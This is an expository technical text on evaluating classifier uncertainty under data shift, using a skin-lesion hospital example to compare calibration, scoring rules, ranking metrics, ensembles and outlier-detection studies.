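### What happens to calibration as data shift

Ovadia and colleagues made an early large comparison. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths to the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is a transformed test, so it gives only indirect evidence about a new hospital. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE across the distortions.

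| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling helped on these images, but its advantage shrank as the distortions grew stronger. On a dataset of online advertisements, where the researchers replaced some categories with random ones, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. Ensembles performed best on the distorted images, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones at medium and high distortion, so size alone did not explain the ensembles' advantage.

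Roschewitz and colleagues ran a more recent study that is closer to the hospital example, because its eight tasks involve real shifts instead of added distortions. They trained 420 models and compared ten ways of adjusting confidence after training, measuring ECE and the Brier score.

Classifiers that started from large pretrained models, such as CLIP and DINOv2, were clearly better calibrated on shifted data than classifiers trained from scratch, whichever adjustment the researchers used. A separate check suggested that this was due to pretraining rather than the models' larger size. Ensembles of three models were also better calibrated than their individual members. Combining pretraining with ensembling gave the best results overall.

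For single models, the most effective adjustment was to add pictures of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the validation data on which the researchers chose the temperature. They added about one texture picture for every ten validation pictures. This improved calibration under shift on every dataset, even for medical scans, and worked at least as well as a more complicated method designed for shifted data. Temperature scaling leaves the chosen label unchanged, so using outliers this way does not lower accuracy, whereas outlier exposure during training can.

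The textures have no right label, so they probably work by raising the temperature, which lowers confidence everywhere. This would also explain why the same adjustment made calibration worse on in-distribution data for several datasets. In effect, the engineers would be accepting some underconfidence at hospital A to guard against overconfidence at hospital B. With ensembles, the textures often made calibration worse under shift too. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend ordinary temperature scaling of each member before averaging. Scaling the averaged prediction gave better calibration on in-distribution data but worse on shifted data.

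Pretraining does not guarantee good calibration under shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 networks, most of them pretrained, on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud and other damage. This is again a transformed test. On two colour-image datasets, average ECE on clean pictures was 0.023 for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.024 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Under heavy cloud it rose to 0.44 and 0.25 respectively. A developer choosing by calibration on clean data would have seen almost no difference between the two groups.

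Temperature scaling and ensembles did not prevent the decline. A Gaussian process on top of the networks roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean pictures. Selective prediction also failed. At the highest cloud level, average accuracy was only 15%, yet nearly all answers were confident enough to pass the cut-off.

### Why calibration at hospital A need not hold at hospital B

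Calibration describes groups of cases, and the make-up of a group can change even if the individual cases don't. Suppose the classifier gives a confidence of 0.9 to 200 photographs from hospital A. It gets all of the easier half right and 80% of the harder half. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated on this group. If hospital B sends only the harder kind, the classifier treats each photograph exactly as before and its confidence stays at 0.9, but its accuracy falls to 80%.

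An unfamiliar camera can cause new errors. Temperature scaling cannot correct for these in advance, because the engineers choose the temperature using hospital A's data. In a simplified case with two labels, a temperature of about 1.1 would reduce the average confidence in hospital A's most confident bin from 0.96 to 0.95, which is the bin's accuracy. Hospital B's most confident bin would need a temperature of about 1.7 to reduce its average confidence from 0.95 to its accuracy of 0.85, and the engineers could not work this out from hospital A's photographs.

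The engineers can sometimes correct for the difference without labels from hospital B, by giving more weight to the photographs from hospital A that resemble hospital B's. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* gives two conditions for this. The probability of each label for a given photograph must be the same at both hospitals, and hospital A must have examples of every kind of photograph that hospital B produces. Both conditions could hold in the example with easy and harder photographs. With a new camera, the second probably fails. If the two hospitals have different shares of melanomas, the first may fail, in which case the engineers need a separate method to correct for the class proportions.

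*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) tested temperature scaling on a real change of hospital. The researchers chose a temperature for each combination of two networks and two conditions using CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, then tested the models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital. The models were slightly underconfident on CheXpert's validation data, so all four temperatures were below 1 (0.746 to 0.820) and raised confidence. A temperature of 0.8, for example, raises a confidence of 0.80 to 0.85.

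On the new hospital's X-rays, the ECE improved in some settings and worsened in others. The study stresses that confidence in wrong answers rose in all four settings, but this was inevitable because any temperature below 1 raises confidence in every answer to a yes-or-no question, right or wrong. The mixed ECE is more informative. It suggests that the adjustment that was correct for the first hospital was as likely to be in the wrong direction as the right one for the second, though this is based on only four settings.

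Other results also show that calibration may not carry over. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a classifier calibrated on two collections of digits had an ECE of 16.2 points on a third, far higher than on the original two. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) describes a rule for deciding how much of a language model's step-by-step reasoning to keep, with a target of at most 5% of the kept parts containing an error. The rule missed its target in one direction of transfer and came close to its target in the other. When the researchers set it on arithmetic problems and applied it to school word problems, 14.8% of the kept parts contained an error, compared with 5.1% in the opposite direction. A successful transfer from hospital B to hospital A would therefore be weak evidence that the transfer from A to B would succeed.

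### New forms of a familiar class

Hospital B may also receive forms of melanoma that hospital A never had, such as the rare kind without dark pigment. The right label is still melanoma, but the training data lacked these forms, so the case lies between a related test and a complement test. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu studied such cases with everyday pictures in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026). In their largest test, they trained a network on 383 specific kinds from 25 broad categories, such as dog and fungus, to recognize the categories, then tested it on 3,872 other kinds from the same categories.

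| ResNet-50, 25 categories | Familiar kinds | New kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 60.7% |
| Average confidence | 93.4% | 82.3% |
| ECE | 2.5 points | 21.7 points |
| ECE after temperature scaling on familiar kinds | 1.4 points | 17.8 points |

Confidence fell by 11 points while accuracy fell by 30. The pattern was similar on other datasets and with four other types of network. Changing the bins altered the growth in calibration error by at most 0.7 points.

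The networks' confidence scores also became worse at separating wrong answers from right ones. The AUROC for this fell by 0.15 to 0.18 on three of the study's four groups of datasets, and by 0.05 on the fourth, where accuracy fell much less. This problem is harder to fix than overconfidence because temperature scaling barely changes how the answers rank by confidence.

Su and colleagues then distorted pictures of the familiar animals until accuracy fell by the same amount as on the new ones. Confidence fell by an average of 18.6 points on the distorted pictures, compared with 10.8 on sharp pictures of the new animals. This is a good reason not to rely on a transformed test to predict how confidence will behave at hospital B. But hospital B's camera does change how pictures look, so the drop in confidence there may lie between the two.

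Pretraining on ImageNet reduced the growth in ECE from 19.2 points to 12.8. Variety in the training data also seemed to help. Calibration on new kinds held up far better for categories with many familiar kinds, such as dogs with 117, than for categories with only a few. When the researchers raised the number of kinds per category from one to four while keeping the number of pictures fixed, the growth in ECE fell from 31 points to 23. For the skin-lesion classifier, this suggests that 1,000 photographs covering many forms of melanoma would prepare it better for hospital B than 1,000 photographs of the most common form.

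## Why accuracy cannot stand in for uncertainty

Accuracy depends only on which label a classifier gives the highest probability, not on how high that probability is. Two classifiers that choose the same label for every photograph have the same accuracy, even if one gives each answer a confidence of 0.55 and the other 0.99. Accuracy is still easier to measure and explain than calibration error or a risk-coverage curve, and a classifier that stays accurate at hospital B is better than one that doesn't.

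Accuracy is even less useful for the vascular lesions, where it is undefined or zero for every classifier. A classifier that spreads its probability evenly over the six labels therefore looks no better than one that gives melanoma a probability of 0.95.

### Four models and their Brier scores

Suppose four models answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a lesion is a melanoma. Three of them are each right on 8 of 10 cases. Of these, the steady model's confidence is always 0.8, the informative model's is 0.95 when it is right and 0.55 when it is wrong, and the overconfident model's is always 0.99. The fourth, the accurate model, is right on 19 of 20 cases, and its confidence is also always 0.99.

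The informative model's Brier score is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.55² = 0.0625. The last column gives the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones.

| Model | Right | Confidence | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.160 | 0.5 |
| Informative | 8 of 10 | 0.95 if right, 0.55 if wrong | 0.0625 | 1 |
| Overconfident | 8 of 10 | 0.99 | 0.196 | 0.5 |
| Accurate | 19 of 20 | 0.99 | 0.049 | 0.5 |

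The Brier score ranks the three equally accurate models sensibly, but the accurate model scores best of the four even though its confidence never changes. A developer who saw only these scores might conclude that this model had the best uncertainty estimates, but its whole advantage comes from making fewer errors.

Log loss penalizes confident errors more heavily, and the informative model has a lower log loss than the accurate one, 0.201 compared with 0.240. But if the accurate model always had a confidence of 0.95 instead of 0.99, its log loss would be 0.199 and it would again score better than the informative model, although its confidence would still not indicate which answers are wrong.

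### Splitting a score into calibration and refinement

Take all the answers to which a model gives confidence c, and suppose that a share a of them are right. Their average Brier score is:

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

This is a shorter form of the earlier three-part split. The term (c − a)² is the reliability part, here called calibration. The term a(1 − a), called refinement, combines uncertainty and resolution. Refinement does not depend on c, and it is small when nearly all the answers in the group are right or nearly all are wrong. Averaging the sum of the two terms over all groups gives the model's Brier score. Every proper scoring rule splits in this way. For log loss, refinement is the entropy of a, and the calibration term is the extra loss from giving confidence c instead of a.

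| Model | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Informative | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Overconfident | 0.036 | 0.160 | 0.196 |
| Accurate | 0.002 | 0.0475 | 0.049 |

The informative model has perfect refinement because its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones completely. (A real model would not be wrong every time its confidence was 0.55. If it were, the engineers could simply reverse those answers.)

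Refinement can improve because the model makes fewer errors or because its confidence separates them better. To remove most of the effect of accuracy, the engineers can compare the Brier score with that of a model that always gives its overall accuracy A as its confidence:

skill = 1 − Brier score / (A(1 − A))

Skill is 0 for the steady model, 0.61 for the informative one, −0.23 for the overconfident one and −0.03 for the accurate one. By this measure, the accurate model's confidence is slightly worse than a constant confidence of 0.95.

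Accuracy can also dominate simpler measures. *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization* (Krishnan and Tickoo, 2020) sorts answers into four groups by whether they are accurate and whether the model is certain. Its main measure is the share of answers that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain. If a model is certain about everything, this share equals its accuracy, so the accurate model scores 0.95. With a confidence cut-off of 0.9, the perfectly calibrated steady model scores only 0.2. The paper also reports the share of wrong answers about which the model is uncertain, which is more revealing here because it is 1 for the informative model and 0 for the accurate one.

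### Whether accuracy carries over to a new source

The best argument for relying on accuracy is that a model's accuracy on in-distribution data often predicts its accuracy on changed data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on the two kinds of data. They put accuracy on a probit scale, which expresses it as a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2, and then fitted a straight line. R² is the share of the variation that the line explains.

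| Training data | Changed data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Re-collected pictures (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | Re-collected pictures (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Animal photographs, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Animal photographs, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

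In most of these cases, accuracy on the changed data was lower but easy to predict. The tumour task from Koh and colleagues' benchmark, the one closest to the hospital example, was an exception. Among models with 95% accuracy on patches from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. Pretraining on ImageNet did not tighten the relation between the two accuracies. Strong data augmentation (artificially varying the training images) reduced the spread but did not remove it. High accuracy at hospital A may therefore be a poor guide even to accuracy at hospital B.

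A linear relation between accuracy on in-distribution data and accuracy on changed data also doesn't determine a model's confidence. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) looked for a similar relation in calibration. For single models, expected calibration error (ECE) on in-distribution data had little correlation with ECE on changed data. A measure based on squared calibration gaps correlated strongly between CIFAR-10 and a changed set with the same classes, but the ImageNet models split into two groups, one with low calibration error on the changed pictures and one with high.

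A later test shows more directly that accuracy can fall without the uncertainty estimates getting much worse. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, applied increasingly strong distortions to ImageNet pictures. At the highest strength, accuracy was below 25%, but the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones by their uncertainty had hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by a similar amount and the AUROC fell too. A developer could not have predicted from the drop in accuracy whether the AUROC would also fall. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's wider range of training pictures may explain the difference. They also warn against using small datasets to choose methods, because the methods ranked very differently on the two datasets in nine of thirteen tasks.

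### Whether ensembles add more than accuracy

Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles had the best calibration on distorted pictures. A popular explanation is that members of an ensemble disagree more about unfamiliar inputs, which gives the ensemble a warning signal that a single network lacks. Abe and colleagues dispute this. They measure the uncertainty of a predictive distribution as U = 1 − Σpₖ², which is zero when one class has all the probability. As with entropy, an ensemble's uncertainty then splits into two parts:

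U(average prediction) = average U of the members + disagreement

Here disagreement is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. In the earlier example of an odd but sharp photograph, each member has a U of 0.02 and the average prediction has a U of 0.50, so disagreement is 0.48.

Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement between ensemble members signals unfamiliar data separately from the members' individual uncertainty. They used ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Disagreement was higher on changed data overall, but it was almost the same on familiar and changed pictures with the same average member uncertainty. The extra disagreement came with a rise in the individual members' uncertainty.

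An ensemble of four small networks and one larger network both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a re-collected test set. They also tended to improve on the same pictures, as the correlation between their gains over a single small network was 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the re-collected one. Across many more models, ensembles did no better on changed data than single networks with similar in-distribution results, whether the measure was accuracy, log loss, Brier score or squared calibration error.

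This is compatible with Ovadia and colleagues' finding that single networks with twice as many filters did not match the ensembles. They tried only one way of enlarging a network, while Abe and colleagues chose a larger network that performed as well as the ensemble. Abe and colleagues also agree that ensembles beat their own members, and they say it can be hard to find a single network that matches an ensemble. Roschewitz and colleagues more recently found that ensembles are better calibrated than their members, but this is consistent with both sides, so it does not settle the dispute.

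There are still good reasons to use an ensemble at hospital B, but a better Brier score there would not show that its members disagreed more because of the new camera. We can also conclude little about vascular lesions from Abe and colleagues' results, because all their changed datasets contained the same classes as the training data.

### When more errors improve the score

The AUROC for wrong against right answers measures only how well confidence ranks the answers, but a method that changes the classifier also changes which answers are wrong. Suppose a classifier makes 10 errors in 100 photographs and has an AUROC of 0.70. A new training method adds 10 more errors, all with lower confidence than any right answer, and leaves the rest of the ranking about the same. The AUROC rises to about (10 × 0.70 + 10 × 1) / 20 = 0.85, although the classifier now makes twice as many errors.

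*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) warns about this and gives a real example. ConfidNet, which trains an extra part of the network to predict the probability of the true class, had a better AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and on CIFAR-100 dropout had the lower AURC, the average risk over all levels of coverage, at 0.067 compared with 0.073 for ConfidNet. ConfidNet was better at finding errors, but the dropout classifier made fewer of them and let fewer through.

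Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC for this reason and used it to compare methods across new sources, new forms of known classes, distortions and new classes. No published method beat plain confidence, or confidence averaged over dropout runs, across all four kinds of change. The table gives their AURCs for the tumour task. DeepGamblers, one of the methods listed, learns a separate score for withholding an answer.

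| Score | Training hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| Confidence averaged over dropout runs | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| ConfidNet | 0.005 | 0.132 |
| DeepGamblers | 0.004 | 0.218 |

DeepGamblers was best at the training hospitals and worst at the new one. ConfidNet beat plain confidence at the new hospital, but results on this dataset varied so much between training runs that the difference may not be meaningful.

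AURC has problems of its own. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, include three of the four researchers who had recommended it. They now object that it gives too much weight to errors with high confidence. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, has a formula that shows how much. If the answers run from the most to the least confident, an error at position j out of n adds this amount to AURC:

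(1/n) · (1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n)

When 100 answers are ranked from most to least confident, an error in first place adds 0.052 to the AURC, and one in fiftieth place adds 0.007, about a seventh as much. Because of this weighting, AURC and AUROC can disagree about which of two models is better. For example, if two models each answer 10 questions, and the first makes errors at positions 1 and 10 while the second makes errors at positions 4 and 5, the first has the better AUROC (0.50 to 0.375) but the worse AURC (0.30 to 0.19).

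Traub and colleagues propose a measure called AUGRC. At each cut-off, it divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all cases, instead of by the number of accepted cases, and it averages this risk over all levels of coverage. At hospital B, the cut-off that accepts 60% of photographs has a risk of 15% by the usual definition and 9% by the new one, because 9% of all the photographs are accepted errors. In the example with ten answers, AUGRC is 0.11 for the first model and 0.13 for the second, so it agrees with the AUROC.

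When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, using AUGRC instead of AURC substantially changed the rankings on five. AUGRC is easier to interpret and probably the better default. But a clinic that automates only its most confident diagnoses may have good reason to give extra weight to errors among them, as AURC does.

Some researchers rescale AURC to remove the effect of accuracy. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, rescales it so that a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1. Traub and colleagues object that this kind of rescaling keeps AURC's uneven weights.

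None of these ranking measures detects overconfidence that affects all answers alike. *ShadowTransfer* (2026), a benchmark for finding shadows in overhead images, addresses this by replacing right-or-wrong errors with log loss in the AURC. When the location changed, the ordinary AURC worsened by 0.136 and the log-loss version by 0.315. The sizes of these increases are not comparable, because one is based on error rate and the other on log loss, so the paper's conclusion that the ordinary version misses more than half of the damage is too strong.

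### Accuracy and the detection of new classes

Accuracy might still indicate how well a model will do on a complement test, since a network that classifies familiar classes more accurately could also be better at detecting an unfamiliar one. Several earlier studies found that more accurate classifiers detect new classes better, but one found the opposite on large datasets. Most of these studies compared networks that differed in design and size as well as training.

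Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 56 ResNet-50 networks that shared the same design and ImageNet training images and differed only in how they were trained. They combined each network with 21 detection methods and tested it on eight outlier sets, ranging from unfamiliar objects to handwritten digits and simple artificial images.

On average, detection improved with accuracy up to 76.19%, the level of the standard network, and declined slightly above it. The rank correlation was 0.38 in the lower range, −0.08 in the upper range and 0.04 overall. Most of the networks in the lower range had undergone adversarial training, which prepares a network for deliberately misleading inputs and lowers its accuracy on ordinary ones, so the rise may not hold for networks that are inaccurate for other reasons. The correlation in the upper range is very weak,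 which suggests that once a network reaches the standard network's accuracy, further gains barely predict how well it detects new classes.

Methods also differed widely around this average. In the upper range, detection fell markedly for two methods that adjust the network's internal activations, and hardly at all for several others. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to training techniques that raise accuracy, such as blending pictures together, which compress the features and make familiar and unfamiliar pictures overlap more. The pairing of network and method explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either choice alone, so a detector that works well on a standard network may work badly on one trained for higher accuracy.

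Some of the decline on near outliers could come from SSB-hard, one of the eight outlier sets. A more accurate network is more likely to recognise the known classes hidden in SSB-hard's images, and its confidence on those images lowers its detection score. This cannot account for the whole decline, because detection also fell on the digits and the artificial images.

Krumpl and colleagues also measured how detection depends on whether the network classifies the familiar pictures correctly. The table gives average AUROCs for three methods. The nearest-neighbour method measures distance in the network's features, and GRAM uses statistics from many of the network's layers.

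| Method | Correct known pictures against outliers | Misclassified known pictures against outliers | Correct against misclassified known pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

Accuracy can affect a complement score directly, as these figures show. If a network classifies a share A of the known pictures correctly, its AUROC against the outliers is A times the first column plus (1 − A) times the second. For plain confidence, raising accuracy from 76% to 80% raises the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.861, even if uncertainty about the outliers stays the same. GRAM's AUROC does not depend on accuracy.

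Researchers disagree about whether tests with new classes should include the known pictures that the model misclassified. Jaeger and colleagues leave them out because it seems wrong to penalize a model for being uncertain about its own mistakes. Krumpl and colleagues want a detector to separate these pictures from outliers too. Hospital A's engineers can avoid choosing by reporting the AUROC both with and without the misclassified lesions.

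### Why accuracy still matters

A model can also do well on tests of uncertainty and be useless. Suppose a classifier gives each of the six lesion types a probability of one sixth for every photograph. If the types are equally common, it is right one time in six and perfectly calibrated. It is also as uncertain as possible about vascular lesions. But every patient still has to see a doctor, so the hospital gains nothing by using it.

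The choice between the informative and the accurate model depends on how many answers doctors can check. Suppose each model diagnoses 100 photographs, and doctors check the least certain answers and correct any errors they find. The accurate model's answers all have the same confidence, so the doctors pick at random.

| Answers checked | Errors left, informative model | Errors left, accurate model |
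|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 4 |

The informative model becomes the better choice once doctors can check about 16 of the 100 answers. Below that, the accurate model leaves fewer errors, even though its confidence is uninformative. Mucsányi and colleagues found a similar trade-off with evidential methods, which train a network to output a distribution over possible probabilities. These methods had the best AUROC for finding errors on ImageNet but were less accurate than the others. This advantage disappeared when the researchers required similar accuracy from all the methods.

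Errors also differ in how much harm they do. *UtilityBench* proves that two systems can have the same AURC while one of them makes the more harmful errors with higher confidence. In the skin clinic, calling a melanoma a mole is usually worse than the reverse, but accuracy and the ranking measures don't distinguish the two errors unless the engineers weight them by harm.

### How to compare models fairly

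The simplest way to match accuracy is to keep the classifier fixed and change only the uncertainty score. *Towards Clear Expectations for Uncertainty Estimation* (Bouvier, Maggio and colleagues, 2022) does this because error-based scores are not directly comparable between classifiers that make different errors. This approach doesn't work for methods that require their own training. For those, engineers can train each method at several network sizes, plot its uncertainty score against its accuracy, and compare the methods where their accuracies are about equal.

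The engineers should match the models' accuracy on data like those in the test. In the tumour task, models with the same accuracy at the training hospitals differed in accuracy by as much as 45 percentage points at the new hospital. The engineers should match on hospital C's photographs to avoid tuning on hospital B, but still report accuracy at hospital B. They should not match accuracies by removing photographs that one model gets wrong, because this would give each model a different test and would probably remove the hardest cases.

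Reports should give accuracy alongside every uncertainty score, but a single figure may not be enough. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a clinical grading task in which about 70% of cases have the same grade. A model that refers every rarer grade to a doctor looks very accurate on the rest, so the paper also reports how often the model misses serious cases among those it keeps. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of error detection in image classification, reports ranking measures separately from the Brier score, log loss and ECE. It also reports the error rate when the model answers 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% of cases, which is easier for a hospital to use than an area under a curve.

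Every comparison should also include plain confidence. On seven tabular datasets, Bouvier and colleagues found that a deep ensemble's plain confidence had an average AUROC of 0.798 for detecting errors. The entropy of its average prediction scored the same, and its epistemic uncertainty scored 0.748. For separating familiar from unfamiliar groups, the best uncertainty score reached 0.579, while a simple measure, the average distance to the ten nearest training cases with the same label, reached 0.639. But some of the unfamiliar groups differed from the training data only in the sex of the people, and the prediction task was the same. A model's uncertainty need not rise on a group it predicts well, so the low scores are weaker evidence against the uncertainty methods than they appear.

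*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) has a good design for testing whether a new score adds anything to the baseline. The baseline combines a simple confidence margin with a measure of how much predictions change when the image is slightly altered, and the study checks whether adding the new score improves the ranking of errors. It fits the weights on half of the original source's test patients and evaluates the combinations on the other half and at external hospitals.

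The engineers also need to calculate the plain-confidence baseline carefully. When a network's confidences are very close to 1, 32-bit arithmetic can round many different values to exactly 1, which erases their order. Jaeger and colleagues found that plain confidence detected a Vision Transformer's errors on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.86 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.95 in 64-bit arithmetic. Rounding alone could therefore make a new method appear to beat plain confidence by nine points.

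## Running both tests on one model and reporting the result

The engineers should run both tests on the same trained network, with the same uncertainty score and cut-off, because a change that improves one result can worsen the other, as outlier exposure did. If a report took its complement result from one version of the classifier and its related result from another, it would not show how either version performs on both tests.

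### The order of work

1. Train the six-class classifier without vascular lesions, and choose every setting on hospital A's validation photographs.
2. Choose the cut-off on those photographs by a simple rule, such as flagging the 30% with the lowest confidence. After this, change nothing.
3. Run the classifier on the 600 held-out photographs from hospital A, the 600 from hospital B and the 100 vascular lesions. Save all six probabilities for every photograph.
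4. Compare the vascular lesions with hospital A's held-out photographs, and compare confidence at hospital B with the errors there. Keep the two results apart.
5. Repeat the whole process with several random seeds (the starting values for training), and set the cut-off by the same rule each time.

Researchers do not always fix the cut-off beforehand. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Joris Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, which are programs that decide whether to reject a network's answer. They gave five of the monitors the cut-off with the best F1 score, which balances the share of errors caught against the share of alarms that are right. Finding that cut-off requires knowing the right answers for the test data. This method is reasonable for comparing monitors, but a hospital would have to choose its cut-off in advance and would probably do worse.

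Some monitors learn what is normal from the training data. Guérin and colleagues found that one of these worked slightly better when they left out the training images that the network misclassified. On average it caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, and about 68% of its alarms were correct either way.

AUROC can vary more between random seeds than between uncertainty measures. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, trained ensembles on CIFAR-10 and tested whether their uncertainty was higher on SVHN's house numbers. Over five runs, mutual information had an average AUROC of 0.760 with a standard deviation of 0.026. Two single runs would differ by about 0.03 on average, while the three measures compared differed by at most 0.016. More seeds do not make up for having only 100 vascular lesions or one new hospital, so the engineers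 should report those limits separately.

### What each outcome suggests

Suppose five classifiers each have 90% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.91 at hospital A, and 75% accuracy on hospital B's photographs. The table gives invented figures for their average confidence on the other two test sets.

| Outcome | Vascular lesions | Hospital B | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty rises properly on both | 0.54 | 0.76 | Other withheld types and hospital C |
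| It rises only on vascular lesions | 0.54 | 0.88 | Hospital B's labels |
| It rises only at hospital B | 0.90 | 0.76 | The network's features |
| It rises on neither | 0.90 | 0.88 | Confidence in errors at hospital A |
| It rises sharply after any change | 0.40 | 0.40 | A new source where accuracy holds up |

A classifier may do well on both tests by chance. For example, if it loses confidence whenever a picture is blurred, and hospital B's pictures are blurry, its average confidence there could happen to match its accuracy. The engineers should check whether its wrong answers at hospital B have lower confidence than its right ones, and then repeat both tests with another withheld type and another hospital.

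If confidence falls on vascular lesions but stays at 0.88 at hospital B, the classifier may be overconfident there, or hospital B may label lesions differently. Hospital A's doctors can check which by relabelling hospital B's photographs. If the classifier agrees with about 88% of their labels, its confidence was appropriate. The vascular lesions may have been easy to detect because they are red, so withholding a less distinctive type might give a worse result.

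If confidence falls at hospital B but not on vascular lesions, the classifier probably responds to picture quality but mistakes the new lesions for known ones. Blurring hospital A's photographs will show whether quality alone lowers its confidence. A linear classifier trained on the network's features, as described earlier, can help show whether those features fail to separate vascular lesions from known ones, or whether they do separate them but the uncertainty score doesn't reflect the difference.

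When confidence barely moves on either test, the engineers should check whether it separates right answers from wrong ones on hospital A's photographs. If it doesn't, the score itself may be the problem, and it makes sense to try entropy or an ensemble on the same photographs next. If it does, the problem is specific to changed data, and training on more varied photographs may help.

A classifier that becomes very uncertain after any change can look excellent if the engineers only measure whether it detects the change. Suppose it flags all 600 photographs from hospital B and none from hospital A. Its AUROC for telling the hospitals apart is 1. But it discards the 450 photographs it classified correctly at hospital B (75% of that hospital's total) and flags none of its 60 errors at hospital A.

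The model's fault is that its confidence falls to 0.40 at hospital B, where its accuracy falls only to 75%. The fault would be clearer on a new source where accuracy stayed at 90%. A high AUROC between the hospitals is not itself a fault, because a classifier whose confidence was always 0.90 at hospital A and 0.75 at hospital B would also score 1, and its average confidence would match its accuracy at both.

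*ImageNet-OOD* suggests another check, which is to compute the scores on an untrained network. It applied seven detection scores to networks with random weights, and the scores still tended to rank blurred pictures as unfamiliar. If a score separates the two hospitals even on an untrained copy of the skin-lesion network, it is probably responding to how the pictures look rather than to anything the network learned.

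The researchers also zoomed in on a picture of an ostrich. The network still labelled it correctly, with 98% confidence. On a score called ViM, the picture ranked as more familiar than 99% of pictures from new classes before the zoom, but only 62% afterwards.

### Methods change places when the test changes

Several studies from 2021 to 2023 found that a method's rank depends on what the test measures. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) examined methods such as SNGP and DDU, which estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single run of one network. It reports that these methods detect outliers competitively but are poorly calibrated when conditions change. Calibration here means how well uncertainty separates wrong answers from right ones, rather than how closely confidence matches accuracy.

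The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones. In the last two columns, the networks label every pixel of a street scene. For the simulated scenes, the networks were trained on midday images from a driving simulator, then tested on images with rain and a lower sun.

| Method | Distorted CIFAR-10 | Distorted street photographs | Simulated change of light and weather |
|---|---|---|---|
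| Single network, entropy | 0.782 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

DDU did worse than guessing on the simulated scenes. In Hofman, Damke and colleagues' benchmark, however, DDU detected outliers for CIFAR-10 better than an ordinary network did, and SNGP detected them worse. The order is reversed for finding errors on the distorted CIFAR-10 pictures here, where SNGP did best and DDU did worst. The two studies trained different networks, so the comparison is loose, but a developer who chose among the three by outlier results alone would have picked DDU.

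Postels and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because much of the information in the features DDU uses is irrelevant to whether the answer is right. A hospital could still use DDU's density score to look for new lesion types and ordinary entropy to look for errors.

They also conclude that SNGP was the only one of these single-run methods to beat the ordinary network consistently. Their figures for the simulated scenes don't support this, because SNGP scored 0.853 there and the ordinary network scored 0.854.

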